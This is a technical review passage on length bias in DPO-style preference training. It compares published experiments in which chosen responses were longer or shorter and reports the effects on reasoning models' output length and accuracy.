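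*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) repeated the analysis across model sizes and found that weaker models extrapolated on length much more than stronger ones. Models also extrapolated more when training kept them closer to the reference model. Park and colleagues found that a smaller β, which lets the model move further from the reference model, gives longer responses. Both findings can hold, because the relation between length and implicit reward can weaken while average length increases.

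### Length as a shortcut

The bias toward longer answers in Park and colleagues' data was small, but some ways of building pairs produce a much larger one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposed building pairs without a judge, taking the chosen response from a larger model and the rejected one from a smaller model of the same family. Lee and colleagues built their unchecked pairs, described earlier, this way.

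Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, compared several such pairs of models with a dataset in which a judging model had ranked responses from many models:

| Chosen response from | Rejected response from | Chosen is longer | Median gap in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by a judge | Many models, ranked by a judge | 55% | 64 |
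| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 82% | 510 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 81% | 524 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion | 87% | 723 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | OLMo 2, 1 billion | 48% | 0 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | OLMo 2, 1 billion | 44% | −8 |

They also derived how well a single irrelevant feature can predict the label. Let $p_c$ be the share of the larger model's responses that have the feature, and $p_r$ the share of the smaller model's. If the two models write independently, the best guess from that feature alone is right with probability

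$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

For example, if 80% of the larger model's responses exceed 2,000 characters and 30% of the smaller model's do, that length cutoff alone predicts the label 75% of the time. Adding more pairs from the same two models won't weaken the shortcut, but drawing the responses from many models can, because the chosen response then won't always come from the model that tends to write more.

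Curci and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on each kind of data. The judged dataset raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the two-generator pairs lowered it by 0.1. Across their experiments, models learned to tell chosen from rejected responses much more reliably on the two-generator pairs, but their benchmark scores didn't improve to match. This is what one would expect if the models were learning a shortcut.

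Length can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers used a loss that averages over tokens, and the OLMo 2 pairs also gave poor results despite having almost no length gap. For one of those pairs, formatting alone was a good predictor of which response was chosen. The study shows that length was an easy shortcut in the Qwen and Gemma data, but not how much it contributed to the poor results.

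Labeling pairs with a judge model can lengthen answers more than labeling them with a rule. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, a model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote responses about 200 characters longer than one trained on labels from the model-size rule. According to the paper, this is likely because GPT-4o favored longer responses.

Using one model for both responses removes differences between generators, but the longest-correct rule can reintroduce a similar shortcut. If correct and incorrect rollouts have the same length distribution, the longest of five correct rollouts will be longer than a random incorrect one five times out of six (83%), about the same rate as in the Qwen pairs. Incorrect rollouts often run longer, so the real rate would usually be lower, and a developer can measure it before training.

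### Padding or useful reasoning

The extra tokens may be useful. A model that has learned to check its work will write more, and checking and rambling look the same in the toy model. Longer output after DPO therefore doesn't by itself show that length bias has done harm.

Comparing accuracy at matched length is more informative. A developer could cut the trained model's chain of thought at the length the starting model used, then ask for an answer. If accuracy doesn't fall, the extra tokens weren't needed. A drop is harder to interpret, because a model that has learned to restate the question twice before starting would also lose accuracy when cut off. It also helps to test the starting model when it is made to write as much as the trained one.

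*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) describes a way to do this with image captions. Adding a constant to the end token's score at every step makes a model stop earlier, and subtracting one makes it continue. The models in this study had the opposite problem, because preference training had made them mention fewer real objects as well as fewer that were not in the image. Lee made the starting model stop earlier, until it named the same share of real objects as a trained one. For three of the four trained models, this alone reproduced 58% to 86% of the reduction in false mentions.

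The result depended on what was held equal. Matching the number of words instead reproduced at most 24%, because the trained models used more words to name the same objects. Chains of thought of equal length could likewise contain very different amounts of reasoning. Forcing a model to keep writing is also a poor substitute for teaching it to reason further. When Lee made the three trained models write longer captions, 94% to 96% of the added object mentions repeated a kind of object the caption had already named.

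For general requests, DPO's benefit shrinks at matched length but survives. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tested three sizes of a model called Tülu 2, whose responses grew by between 39% and 45% under DPO. They compared the win rates, judged by GPT-4, against a fixed set of reference answers and against reference answers of similar length:

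| Parameters | Gain from DPO, fixed references | Gain from DPO, references of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 13 billion | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 70 billion | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

As measured by the judge, most of the improvement therefore came from something other than length. Matching lengths directly is safer than adjusting the score afterwards. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which corrects for length statistically, still ranged from 23% to 29% for one model when only the requested length changed.

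Another test, which needs no judge, is to measure how much answers lengthen on easy problems, such as those the starting model solves in all of 32 rollouts. Accuracy on these problems can barely improve, so longer answers bring little benefit. If length grows mainly on hard problems, and the pass rate rises with it, the model is probably reasoning more. If length grows by the same factor on all problems, the model has probably just learned to write more, as the toy does with its single stopping probability.

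## Experiments in which the chosen answers were longer

Several groups have trained models on preference pairs in which the chosen response was longer than the rejected one, sometimes deliberately. The trained models nearly always wrote longer responses. It is harder to tell whether they also reasoned better, because the chosen and rejected responses usually differed in other ways too, such as which model wrote them or whether they were correct.

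### Long answers from a stronger model

In *Thinking Preference Optimization*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, on about 17,000 long solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy and output length rose at first but levelled off after about 1,200 steps. New long solutions are expensive to collect, so to improve the model further, the researchers reused the old ones as chosen responses in DPO. For the rejected responses, they had a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, write short solutions to the same problems.

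In 8,080 of the pairs both solutions gave the same final answer, and in the other 2,000 the answers differed. For 80% of the data, then, correctness can't have determined the label. These are the results before and after DPO:

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, competition problems | 82.8% | 83.4% | 5,603 | 7,568 |
| AIME 2024, a harder competition | 20.0% | 26.7% | 21,579 | 23,901 |
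| GPQA Diamond, science | 35.4% | 36.9% | 5,845 | 7,933 |
| GSM8K | 93.9% | 93.0% | 1,310 | 1,599 |
| OlympiadBench, olympiad problems | 44.5% | 46.9% | 11,251 | 14,200 |
| Mean | 55.3% | 57.4% | 9,117 | 11,040 |

The paper's headline 8.6% improvement in accuracy is an average of the relative gains on five tests. Mean accuracy rose by only 2.1 points, or 3.8% of its starting value. Most of the 8.6% comes from AIME, which has only 30 problems. The model solved eight of them instead of six, a relative gain of a third. Without AIME, the average relative gain is about 2.3% and mean accuracy rises by 0.9 points. The paper's 25.9% increase in length is also an average of relative changes, while the mean number of tokens rose by 21%.

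Yang and colleagues repeated the DPO stage on two public models and on three sizes of Qwen2.5 that they had fine-tuned for a single pass through the data. The table gives the change in mean accuracy, in points:

| Starting model | All five tests | Without AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, main experiment | +2.1 | +0.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −1.3 | +1.7 |
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | +2.5 | +2.3 |
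| Qwen2.5-3B, single pass | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, single pass | +1.0 | +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, single pass | +2.7 | +0.8 |

The DeepSeek model improved from 87.4% to 91.2% on MATH500, which the abstract mentions. On AIME, however, it fell from 56.7% to 43.3%, or from 17 problems solved to 13. According to a footnote, a few problems make a large difference on such a small test. This is fair, but it applies equally to the AIME gain behind the 8.6%.

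If AIME is excluded, all six models improve, but the gains are small and individual scores are noisy. When Yang and colleagues tested Bespoke-Stratos-7B at three sampling temperatures, DPO changed its GPQA score by −4.1, +7.2 and +5.5 points. Averaged over the three temperatures, the model improved on all five tests, by 0.7 to 4.6 points.

So DPO on these pairs probably improved accuracy a little, but length is only one possible reason. DeepSeek-R1 is a far stronger model than the one that wrote the rejected responses, and it writes in a different style, with many interjections such as "wait" and "hmm". It was probably also right more often in the 2,000 pairs where the answers differed. DPO also trained the model further on solutions from its own fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues could have separated the effect of length from that of the teacher by using short DeepSeek-R1 solutions as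 the rejected responses, but they didn't try this. They also set β at 0.01, a tenth of the value Pang and colleagues used on GSM8K, and Park and colleagues found that a smaller β gives longer outputs.

One of their experiments suggests that a larger length gap doesn't help. They trained Bespoke-Stratos-7B on three sets of 1,000 pairs, with average length gaps of 621, 1,525 and 4,758. Mean accuracy was 58.2% with the smallest gap, 55.2% with the middle one and 55.7% with the largest. Most of the difference comes from AIME again, and without it the three are within 0.6 points of each other. The sets probably differ in difficulty too, since DeepSeek-R1 writes more on harder problems. Still, if the model were learning longer reasoning from these pairs, one would expect the largest gap to do better.

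An example in the paper shows how hard it can be to separate useful checking from padding. The question is how many two-digit numbers are factors of both 100 and 150. Before DPO, the model found 10, 25 and 50, dismissed 10 as a single-digit number and answered 2. After DPO, it also began with 2, then switched between 2 and 3 several times before checking 10, 25 and 50 one by one. The extra text contained the correction, along with a lot of repetition.

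Training a model to write longer answers is easier to justify when it writes too little. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that, after fine-tuning, skipped its reasoning in 64.5% of responses. The developers built pairs in which the chosen and rejected responses differed more in their reasoning than in their final answers. DPO on these pairs restored the reasoning and recovered some of the benchmark accuracy the model had lost. A model that already writes 5,000 tokens per problem has much less to gain from longer answers.

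### Correct answers that happened to be longer

Tian and colleagues removed the difference in teacher by having DeepSeek-R1 write both responses in each pair. The chosen response was the model's best attempt at a question, and the rejected one was its worst, which also had to fail verification. The questions covered mathematics, code, science, instruction following and general reasoning.

The chosen responses averaged 25,147 characters and the rejected ones 22,663, although nobody selected them by length. The medians were further apart, at 19,510 and 16,235. Hassid and colleagues found the opposite for competition mathematics, where the longest attempts were the least accurate. The mixture of subjects may explain the difference, but the paper doesn't break down length by subject. Developers can't assume that correct responses will be shorter.

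The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model, already fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output, in two ways. One was plain DPO. The other was a length-desensitised version of the loss, which gives less weight to the tokens by which the longer response exceeds the shorter one. These are the scores, in percent:

| Test | Before | Plain DPO | Length-desensitised |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 75.8 | 78.5 | 77.5 |
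| GPQA Diamond | 66.3 | 65.7 | 66.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 64.2 | 64.2 | 67.1 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 59.7 | 74.5 |
| Arena-Hard, open-ended requests | 78.9 | 86.4 | 89.0 |
| Mean | 71.6 | 70.9 | 74.9 |

And these are the average output lengths in tokens:

| Test | Before | Plain DPO | Length-desensitised |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 10,269 | 12,260 | 11,533 |
| GPQA Diamond | 6,109 | 8,502 | 7,634 |
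| LiveCodeBench | 10,735 | 12,709 | 12,669 |
| IFEval | 1,073 | 1,363 | 1,307 |
| Arena-Hard | 3,181 | 4,361 | 4,080 |
| Mean | 6,273 | 7,839 | 7,445 |

Plain DPO lengthened output by 25%, and the extra tokens had no consistent relation to accuracy. The model wrote 39% more on GPQA and scored slightly lower. It wrote 18% more on programming problems and did no better, but on AIME it wrote 19% more and gained 2.7 points. The large gain on Arena-Hard may partly reflect the longer output, because a model judges that test and may score longer answers higher.

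Tian and colleagues attribute the fall on IFEval to verbosity, but their own figures make this doubtful. On that test, the two trained models' responses differed in average length by only 56 tokens, or about 4%, while their scores differed by 14.8 points. A few very long responses could have little effect on the average, but it seems more likely that plain DPO changed the model too much in some other way. Giving the extra tokens less weight makes the updates smaller as well as less sensitive to length. Lu and colleagues saw an even larger fall on IFEval when the chosen responses were always shorter, so longer chosen responses are not the only way to damage instruction following.

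The new loss still lengthened output by 19%, about three quarters of the increase under plain DPO. It gave the extra tokens a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 in plain DPO, which may account for part of the increase. The rest could come from the model learning that length predicts the label, or that working harder on a problem helps. The correct answers in these pairs were also the longer ones, so the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

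### Correct answers sorted by length

Yin and colleagues came closer to testing the longest-correct rule. They built a tree of partial solutions for each problem, with one model writing most of the steps and another reflecting on them. When a branch reached a wrong answer, the search could go back, reflect on the mistake and continue, so a problem could have several correct paths of different lengths. They made three DPO datasets, one each with long, medium and short correct paths as the chosen responses. The rejected response was an incorrect path that shared as little of its opening as possible with the chosen one.

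They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that they had fine-tuned on paths from such trees. The main problem they were studying was that models kept reflecting or repeating themselves and never answered. The table gives what are evidently the shares of responses without a final answer after training on each dataset:

| Test | Long | Middle | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.4% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
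| MATH | 28.4% | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| AIME, 60 problems | 51.7% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Planning | 6.4% | 6.4% | 6.2% |
| Instructions in Chinese | 32.3% | 4.2% | 1.9% |
| Instructions in English | 22.4% | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| Instructions in other languages | 18.7% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

Long paths hurt performance most on instruction following, where extended reflection is least useful. Short paths had little advantage over middle ones except on MATH. On AIME, short paths did worst, with six more unanswered problems than middle paths, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

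This comparison holds more constant than the others, since the same search produced all the chosen responses and all of them were correct. But longer paths in the search tree probably also contain more mistakes followed by reflection, because that is how the search extends a path. During the search, a program checked the models' answers and returned the results to them. The trained model has no such signal, so if it has learned to reflect and try again, it may not stop when it should. The rejected responses also changed with the chosen ones, so the length gaps between them are unknown. The share of unanswered questions measures neither accuracy nor output length.

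The paper's main results are less favourable to short paths. They give accuracy, with the share of unanswered questions in brackets:

| Training | MATH | Instructions in English |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 51.4% (5.4%) | 76.6% (1.7%) |
| Then plain DPO | 41.8% (31.8%) | 6.3% (90.9%) |
| DPO with the shortest correct paths | 28.0% (46.4%) | 44.7% (44.7%) |
| The same, with softened labels | 48.6% (15.0%) | 66.4% (15.6%) |
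| The same, with a likelihood term too | 48.6% (8.6%) | 78.9% (1.9%) |

Choosing the shortest correct paths recovered about half of the instruction-following score but made MATH considerably worse. The 46.4% of MATH problems left unanswered also differs from the 16.2% in the earlier comparison, so the two presumably used different training settings. Changing the loss helped more than changing which paths were chosen. One change softened the labels, treating each preference as having a small chance of being wrong, which limits how far training pushes the margin. The other added a likelihood term like the one that helped Pang and colleagues. Even with both changes, the model was no better at MATH than before DPO.

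### Length as the only criterion

A purer test of length is available only outside mathematics. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, wanted to make models more accurate on factual questions without an outside checker. They sampled 30 responses to each question and preferred those whose statements recurred in the other samples. To see whether the statements mattered, they also built pairs by length alone. The chosen response was the longest sample in one version and the shortest in another, and the rejected response in both was a random sample.

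The same model, Phi-3 Mini with about 4 billion parameters, wrote both responses, and no check for correctness affected the label. After DPO, the researchers had the models write biographies, counted the factual claims and checked them against Wikipedia:

| Training | Claims that were correct | Claims per response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% to 42.9% | 85 to 88 |
| Longest response chosen | 41.3% | 97.6 |
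| Shortest response chosen | 42.8% | 10.6 |
| Full method | 51.8% | 67.1 |

Preferring the longest response led to 10% to 14% more claims than the untrained model made, depending on that model's sampling temperature, and the claims were no more accurate. Preferring the shortest cut the number of claims by almost nine tenths and left their accuracy about the same. Chen and colleagues conclude that favouring either extreme harms accuracy. Both versions were less accurate than their full method, but neither differed much in accuracy from the untrained model.

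The asymmetry is surprising because lengths usually have a long upper tail, so the longest of 30 responses should differ more in length from a random one than the shortest does. Learning to stop early may be easier than learning to produce more content.

Another of their experiments shows how much a small length gap can matter. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they took the five highest-scoring responses to each question as chosen and the five lowest-scoring as rejected. They then replaced one or two of the rejected responses with others picked for their length. The chosen responses stayed the same, so only the rejected side of the gap moved:

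| Rejected responses picked for length | Average length of chosen against rejected | Claims per response, general questions | Claims per response, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% longer | 150.6 | 83.2 |
| One of five | 1.1% longer | 140.2 | 73.9 |
| Two of five | 0.4% shorter | 127.8 | 68.0 |

The untrained model made 121.2 claims on the general questions and 61 in the biographies. Closing a length gap of less than 4% therefore removed more than two thirds of the growth in claims. The share of correct claims also rose slightly, from 79.6% to 81.4% on the general questions and from 57.3% to 59.7% in the biographies. The replacements may also have differed from the originals in how factual they were, so length may not explain the whole effect. The same change had only a small effect on Phi-3 Mini, in the expected direction.

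Park and colleagues had already seen output length double after training on pairs that slightly favoured longer responses. In the Llama experiment, the researchers deliberately changed the length gap between chosen and rejected responses, and output length changed with it.

### No direct test under plain DPO

No published experiment appears to compare the longest, the shortest and a random correct rollout as the chosen response under plain DPO while keeping the rejected responses and training settings the same. Yin and colleagues come closest, but their rejected responses changed along with the chosen ones, and they compared only the shares of unanswered questions.

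Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) used the longest-correct rule in *Think-RM* to train a model that judges which of two responses is better. They had a reasoning model write several judgements of each pair, then fine-tuned on the longest one that agreed with the known label, because they thought long judgements contain more self-reflection. They acknowledge that the fine-tuned model learned redundant steps from this data, and they then used reinforcement learning to refine its reasoning. Later in the paper, they treat a long judgement as a sign that the comparison was ambiguous and give it less weight.

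The best-controlled comparison of length rules comes from reinforcement learning. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *BPPO*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K with a variant of GRPO. At each step the model wrote 16 solutions to a problem, but the update used only one correct and one incorrect solution. The researchers varied which two they kept:

| Correct solution | With the shortest incorrect solution | With the longest incorrect solution |
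|---|---|---|
| Longest | 493 tokens, 74.5% accuracy | 297 tokens, 75.5% accuracy |
| Shortest | 159 tokens, 76.6% accuracy | 117 tokens, 39.8% accuracy |

When both solutions in each pair were picked at random, the model averaged 248 tokens per answer and scored 76.8% on grade-school problems. Pairing the longest correct solution with the shortest incorrect one raised the average to 493 tokens and lowered the score by 2.4 points, to 74.4%. The drop is modest but probably real, since repeated runs in the main experiments usually differed by about half a point.

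The choice of incorrect solution mattered too, as the length gaps in the earlier example of eight rollouts would suggest. With the longest correct solution, switching from the shortest to the longest incorrect one removed most of the extra length. With the shortest correct solution, the same switch wrecked the model's accuracy. Zhao and colleagues explain that penalising short wrong answers keeps the model from learning that brevity alone is good. (The developers of Sky-T1-Flash, a model trained to reason more briefly, likewise included some pairs in which the correct answer was the longer one.)

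These numbers may not apply to DPO on a fixed set of pairs, where a length bias can't compound. However, the loss that Zhao and colleagues describe averages over the tokens of each response, so selecting the solutions by length was enough to cause the doubling without a sum over tokens like the one in DPO.

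## Experiments in which the chosen answers were shorter

Developers can use the same verified rollouts to shorten a model's answers, by making the shortest correct one the chosen response. The idea became popular once reasoning models started writing thousands of tokens on easy questions. Griggs, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *Think Less, Achieve More* that their own Sky-T1-32B-Preview wrote over 1,000 tokens in reply to "What is 1+1?". Training on short chosen answers nearly always makes a model write less, but it sometimes makes the model worse at hard problems.

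### Which longer answers to reject

*Kimi k1.5* used DPO, among other methods, to train a model to write short chains of thought while keeping most of the ability of a long-reasoning model. The chosen response was the shortest correct solution. The rejected responses were longer incorrect solutions and correct ones at least 1.5 times as long as the chosen one. In the earlier example of eight rollouts, the 420-token solution is chosen over all three incorrect ones and over the correct ones of 640, 980 and 1,450 tokens. The length gap is negative in all six pairs and averages −708 tokens.

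In Natalia's case, this rule prefers A to B, C and E. It never rejects D, which halves 48 and stops, because D is shorter than A. So none of the pairs can teach the model that an answer may be too short. The short-reasoning model scored 60.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 77.5% for the long-reasoning one, but the short-reasoning model combined several techniques, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the pairs.

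*ChainPrune* has stricter thresholds. It rejects a correct solution only if that solution has at least five more steps than the chosen one and 1.5 times as many tokens, and it rejects an incorrect solution only if that solution has more steps and more tokens. It counts steps because a model can save tokens by writing in terse fragments without reasoning more directly. The same correct solution had both the fewest tokens and the fewest steps on only 34% of the training questions.

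Even so, the method always chooses the candidate with the fewest tokens. If one solution has both the fewest tokens and the fewest steps, the method takes it. Otherwise, it takes the one with the fewest tokens among those that no other solution beats on both measures, and the solution with the fewest tokens overall is always in that group. The step count therefore affects only which solutions the method rejects. More unusually, before choosing, the method joins steps from different rollouts that mean the same thing, so the chosen solution can be shorter than any the model sampled.

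In *RetroThinker*, Shih, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a looser rule for a speech model, where a long chain of thought delays the spoken reply. Their chosen responses were correct and concise, and their rejected ones were incorrect. They had first taught the model to check and correct its own steps, which added about two seconds to the delay. The best version, which was trained with DPO and began reasoning before the user had finished speaking, was 11 points more accurate than a model without self-correction, with nearly the same delay.

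### Sky-T1-32B-Flash

Griggs and colleagues had Sky-T1-32B-Preview answer 12,000 mathematics questions eight times each. They chose the shortest correct answer, rejected the longest correct one, and dropped questions with fewer than two correct answers. This rule gives a gap of −1,030 tokens for the eight rollouts above. They trained with SimPO, a method similar to DPO that averages log-probabilities over tokens and uses no reference model.

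The model's answers became shorter, and its accuracy mostly held on MATH500, GPQA and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. But accuracy fell on AIME 2024, on the hardest level of MATH500, and on the medium and hard problems in LiveCodeBench. The researchers concluded that the model was now "underthinking" problems that needed more work.

To restore accuracy in mathematics, they took 1,000 more pairs from the same rollouts. In each pair, the rejected response was the shortest incorrect answer, and the chosen response was the shortest correct answer longer than the rejected one. In the example, the 980-token solution is chosen over the 700-token incorrect one, a gap of +280 tokens. With these pairs added, the model matched its starting accuracy on the hardest mathematics.

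Although the pairs covered only mathematics, they had shortened coding answers by more than 25% and lowered accuracy on the harder coding problems. The researchers fixed this differently, by adding 500 pairs from coding problems that again preferred the shortest correct answer to the longest. Coding accuracy returned to its starting level, and coding answers became shorter still, so the fix didn't require pairs that favoured longer answers. The model had probably learned from the mathematics pairs to shorten answers in a way that didn't suit code, and the new pairs taught it to write coding answers that were short but sufficient.

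The 1,000 mathematics pairs favor a longer answer only when a shorter attempt at the same question has failed. These pairs must come from questions that the model sometimes gets wrong, so the model may also learn to write more when a question looks hard. However, the experiment doesn't show that length improved accuracy, because these were also the first pairs to include incorrect answers. Any pairs of correct and incorrect answers might have restored some accuracy. Adding 1,000 pairs in which the correct answer was shorter would have tested this.

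The final recipe used about 10,000 pairs and added an editing step. A second model split each chosen mathematics solution into its successive attempts, then kept the first correct attempt and one more. Keeping only the first correct attempt reduced accuracy, so a single recheck seems to help enough to justify the extra tokens. The editing may also have shortened the chosen answers in the 1,000 added pairs, which would make the length gaps during training smaller than the selection rule implies.

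NovaSky, the Berkeley team that built the model, published these results:

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 88.6% | 88.6% | 2,124 | 1,417 |
| AIME 2024 | 43.3% | 43.3% | 6,881 | 4,365 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 87.4% | 89.0% | 3,415 | 2,265 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 56.8% | 56.3% | 8,263 | 4,389 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 17.9% | 17.9% | 14,564 | 6,199 |
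| MMLU | 82.4% | 81.7% | 1,087 | 799 |
| GPQA Diamond | 56.8% | 56.6% | 3,503 | 2,148 |

Answer length fell by 26% to 57% with almost no change in accuracy, and the whole procedure cost about $275 in computing. The largest reduction was on hard coding problems. The model fails more than 80% of these, so most of the tokens saved there probably came from failed attempts.

### Training only on questions the model always solves

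Another way to protect hard problems is to leave them out of the training data. *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sampled 16 answers to each of 1,389 mathematics questions and kept only the questions on which all 16 were correct. This left 988 questions for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 488 for a 1.5-billion-parameter version. For each question, the shortest answer was the chosen response and the longest was the rejected one. Training used 400 pairs, in 50 steps of eight.

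Output length fell by more than half on average across six mathematics tests. Mean accuracy rose by 0.1 points for the smaller model and fell by 0.3 points for the larger one. On AIME 2024 the larger model went from 51.5% to 48.8%, so accuracy may drop slightly on hard problems. The larger model's coding answers became 34% shorter with no loss of accuracy, although none of the training questions involved code.

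The researchers also trained the larger model on the questions it sometimes or never solved:

| Pass rate of training questions | Average length of chosen answers | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 92.2% | 4,223 |
| All 16 correct | 2,232 | 91.4% | 2,033 |
| Some correct | 3,637 | 91.8% | 2,468 |
| None correct | 3,681 | 92.0% | 3,130 |

In the last row, every chosen answer was wrong. The model still wrote 26% less and was about as accurate as before, which is good evidence that it learned about length and very little about correctness. The reduction was smaller than in the other rows, perhaps because the chosen answers were longer or because there were only 52 such questions.

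These figures come from a loss that the researchers call LCPO (length controlled preference optimisation):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LCPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} - \log\frac{p_r}{1-p_r}\right), \qquad p = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

Here $p$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to a response's tokens, and the subscripts mark the chosen and rejected responses. If $p_c$ is 0.8 and $p_r$ is 0.75, the odds are 4 and 3, and the loss is −log(4/7), or 0.56. This loss function matches the preference part of ORPO, an older method that adds a likelihood term for the chosen response.

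Hong and colleagues concluded that the likelihood term in the loss interferes with learning a length preference. Once the model prefers the chosen response by a large margin, the preference term shrinks while the likelihood term remains, so training becomes imitation of the chosen text. On the same pairs, ORPO shortened MATH500 answers by 26% and LCPO by 52%. As the researchers increased the weight of ORPO's preference term, its results approached those of LCPO.

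Plain DPO reduced length by 33% and SimPO by only 11%. This is surprising because Griggs and colleagues preferred SimPO for giving shorter answers than DPO. But Hong and colleagues trained SimPO with a tenth of the learning rate they used for DPO and LCPO, which could easily explain the difference over 50 steps. They also limited the training context to about 2,300 tokens. This would have cut off many of the rejected answers, so the model may have been trained on chosen answers that ended and rejected ones that didn't.

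### How DPO can make short correct answers less likely

*ChainPrune* came to the opposite conclusion about the likelihood term. Its experiments applied Kimi's pairing rule to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with plain DPO, then compared this with ChainPrune's own pairs and a loss that includes the term. Both sets of pairs came from 16 rollouts on each of 9,967 mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy averaged over 16 runs:

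| Test | Before | Kimi's rule, plain DPO | ChainPrune |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 92.4% | 90.4% | 93.0% |
| AMC 2023, a high-school competition | 90.5% | 86.9% | 91.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 54.8% | 51.3% | 58.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 42.3% | 38.3% | 42.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 31.3% | 17.0% | 35.0% |

Under Kimi's rule, coding accuracy fell by nearly half, and the length of correct coding answers fell from 3,961 tokens to 1,953. As with Sky-T1, training on short mathematics answers hurt coding performance. The same rule did little harm to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose coding score didn't change.

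Much of the damage came from the loss function rather than the pairs. When the researchers added the likelihood term to DPO on Kimi's pairs, accuracy rose from 90.4% to 92.8% on MATH500 and from 51.3% to 55.8% on AIME 2024. The answers also became a little shorter.

The paper explains the damage with what earlier work called gradient entanglement. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. A small DPO step moves the parameters in the direction $g_c - g_r$, so the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

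$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) \propto \|g_c\|^2 - g_c \cdot g_r, \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) \propto g_c \cdot g_r - \|g_r\|^2$$

The margin always grows, but if the two responses share a lot of wording, $g_c \cdot g_r$ can exceed $\|g_c\|^2$, which makes the chosen response less likely. For example, if $\|g_c\|^2$ is 1, $\|g_r\|^2$ is 4 and $g_c \cdot g_r$ is 1.5, the log-likelihood of the chosen response changes by −0.5 and that of the rejected one by −2.5. Adding a likelihood term that doubles the weight on $g_c$ changes these values to +0.5 and −1.

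Both probabilities are probably especially likely to fall when the chosen response is shorter than the rejected one. Each response's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so the longer response will often have the larger gradient, and both probabilities fall only when the rejected response's gradient is larger. If the chosen response were long and the rejected one short, the more likely failure would be that both become more probable.

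*ChainPrune* tracked 1,000 pairs in which the chosen response was the shorter one through DPO training. Both responses became less likely in 75.4% of pairs, and both became more likely in 21.2%. The chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended, in only 3.4%. Averaging over tokens, as SimPO does, helped only a little, since the two likelihoods still moved in the same direction in 85.6% of pairs, compared with 96.6% under DPO.

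The two findings about the likelihood term may both be right. Hong and colleagues compared ORPO with its preference part alone, and did not test adding the term to DPO. They also trained on only 400 pairs, perhaps too few for falling probabilities to do much harm. A developer running a full pass of plain DPO over thousands of pairs in which the chosen answer is shorter has more reason to include the term.

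*ChainPrune* also tested how short the chosen response needs to be, using the shortest, 5th-shortest or 10th-shortest correct solution:

| Chosen solution | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 92.4% | 3,709 | 54.8% | 7,346 |
| 10th-shortest | 92.6% | 2,427 | 56.7% | 6,576 |
| 5th-shortest | 92.0% | 2,376 | 58.3% | 6,471 |
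| Shortest | 93.0% | 2,170 | 58.3% | 5,688 |

Accuracy hardly depends on which solution is chosen. On MATH500, choosing even the 10th-shortest solution gave most of the reduction in length, presumably because the rejected responses were longer still. A developer who worries about very short solutions can therefore choose one of medium length and still get much shorter answers.

### Letting difficulty decide

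In Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAST*, the preferred length depends on how often the model solves the question. They sampled 20 answers to each question in the MATH training set and computed a token budget:

$$L_{\text{budget}} = p\,\bar{L} + (1-p)\,L_{\max}$$

Here $p$ is the pass rate, $\bar{L}$ is the average length of the correct answers, and $L_{\max}$ is the length cap of 4,096 tokens. A question the model always solves gets a budget equal to the average length of its correct answers, and one it never solves gets the full cap. Each answer's reward depends on $\lambda$, the fraction by which its length exceeds the budget. A correct answer scores $0.5 - 0.5\lambda$, but never less than 0.1. An incorrect one scores $0.9\lambda - 0.1$, but never more than −0.1.

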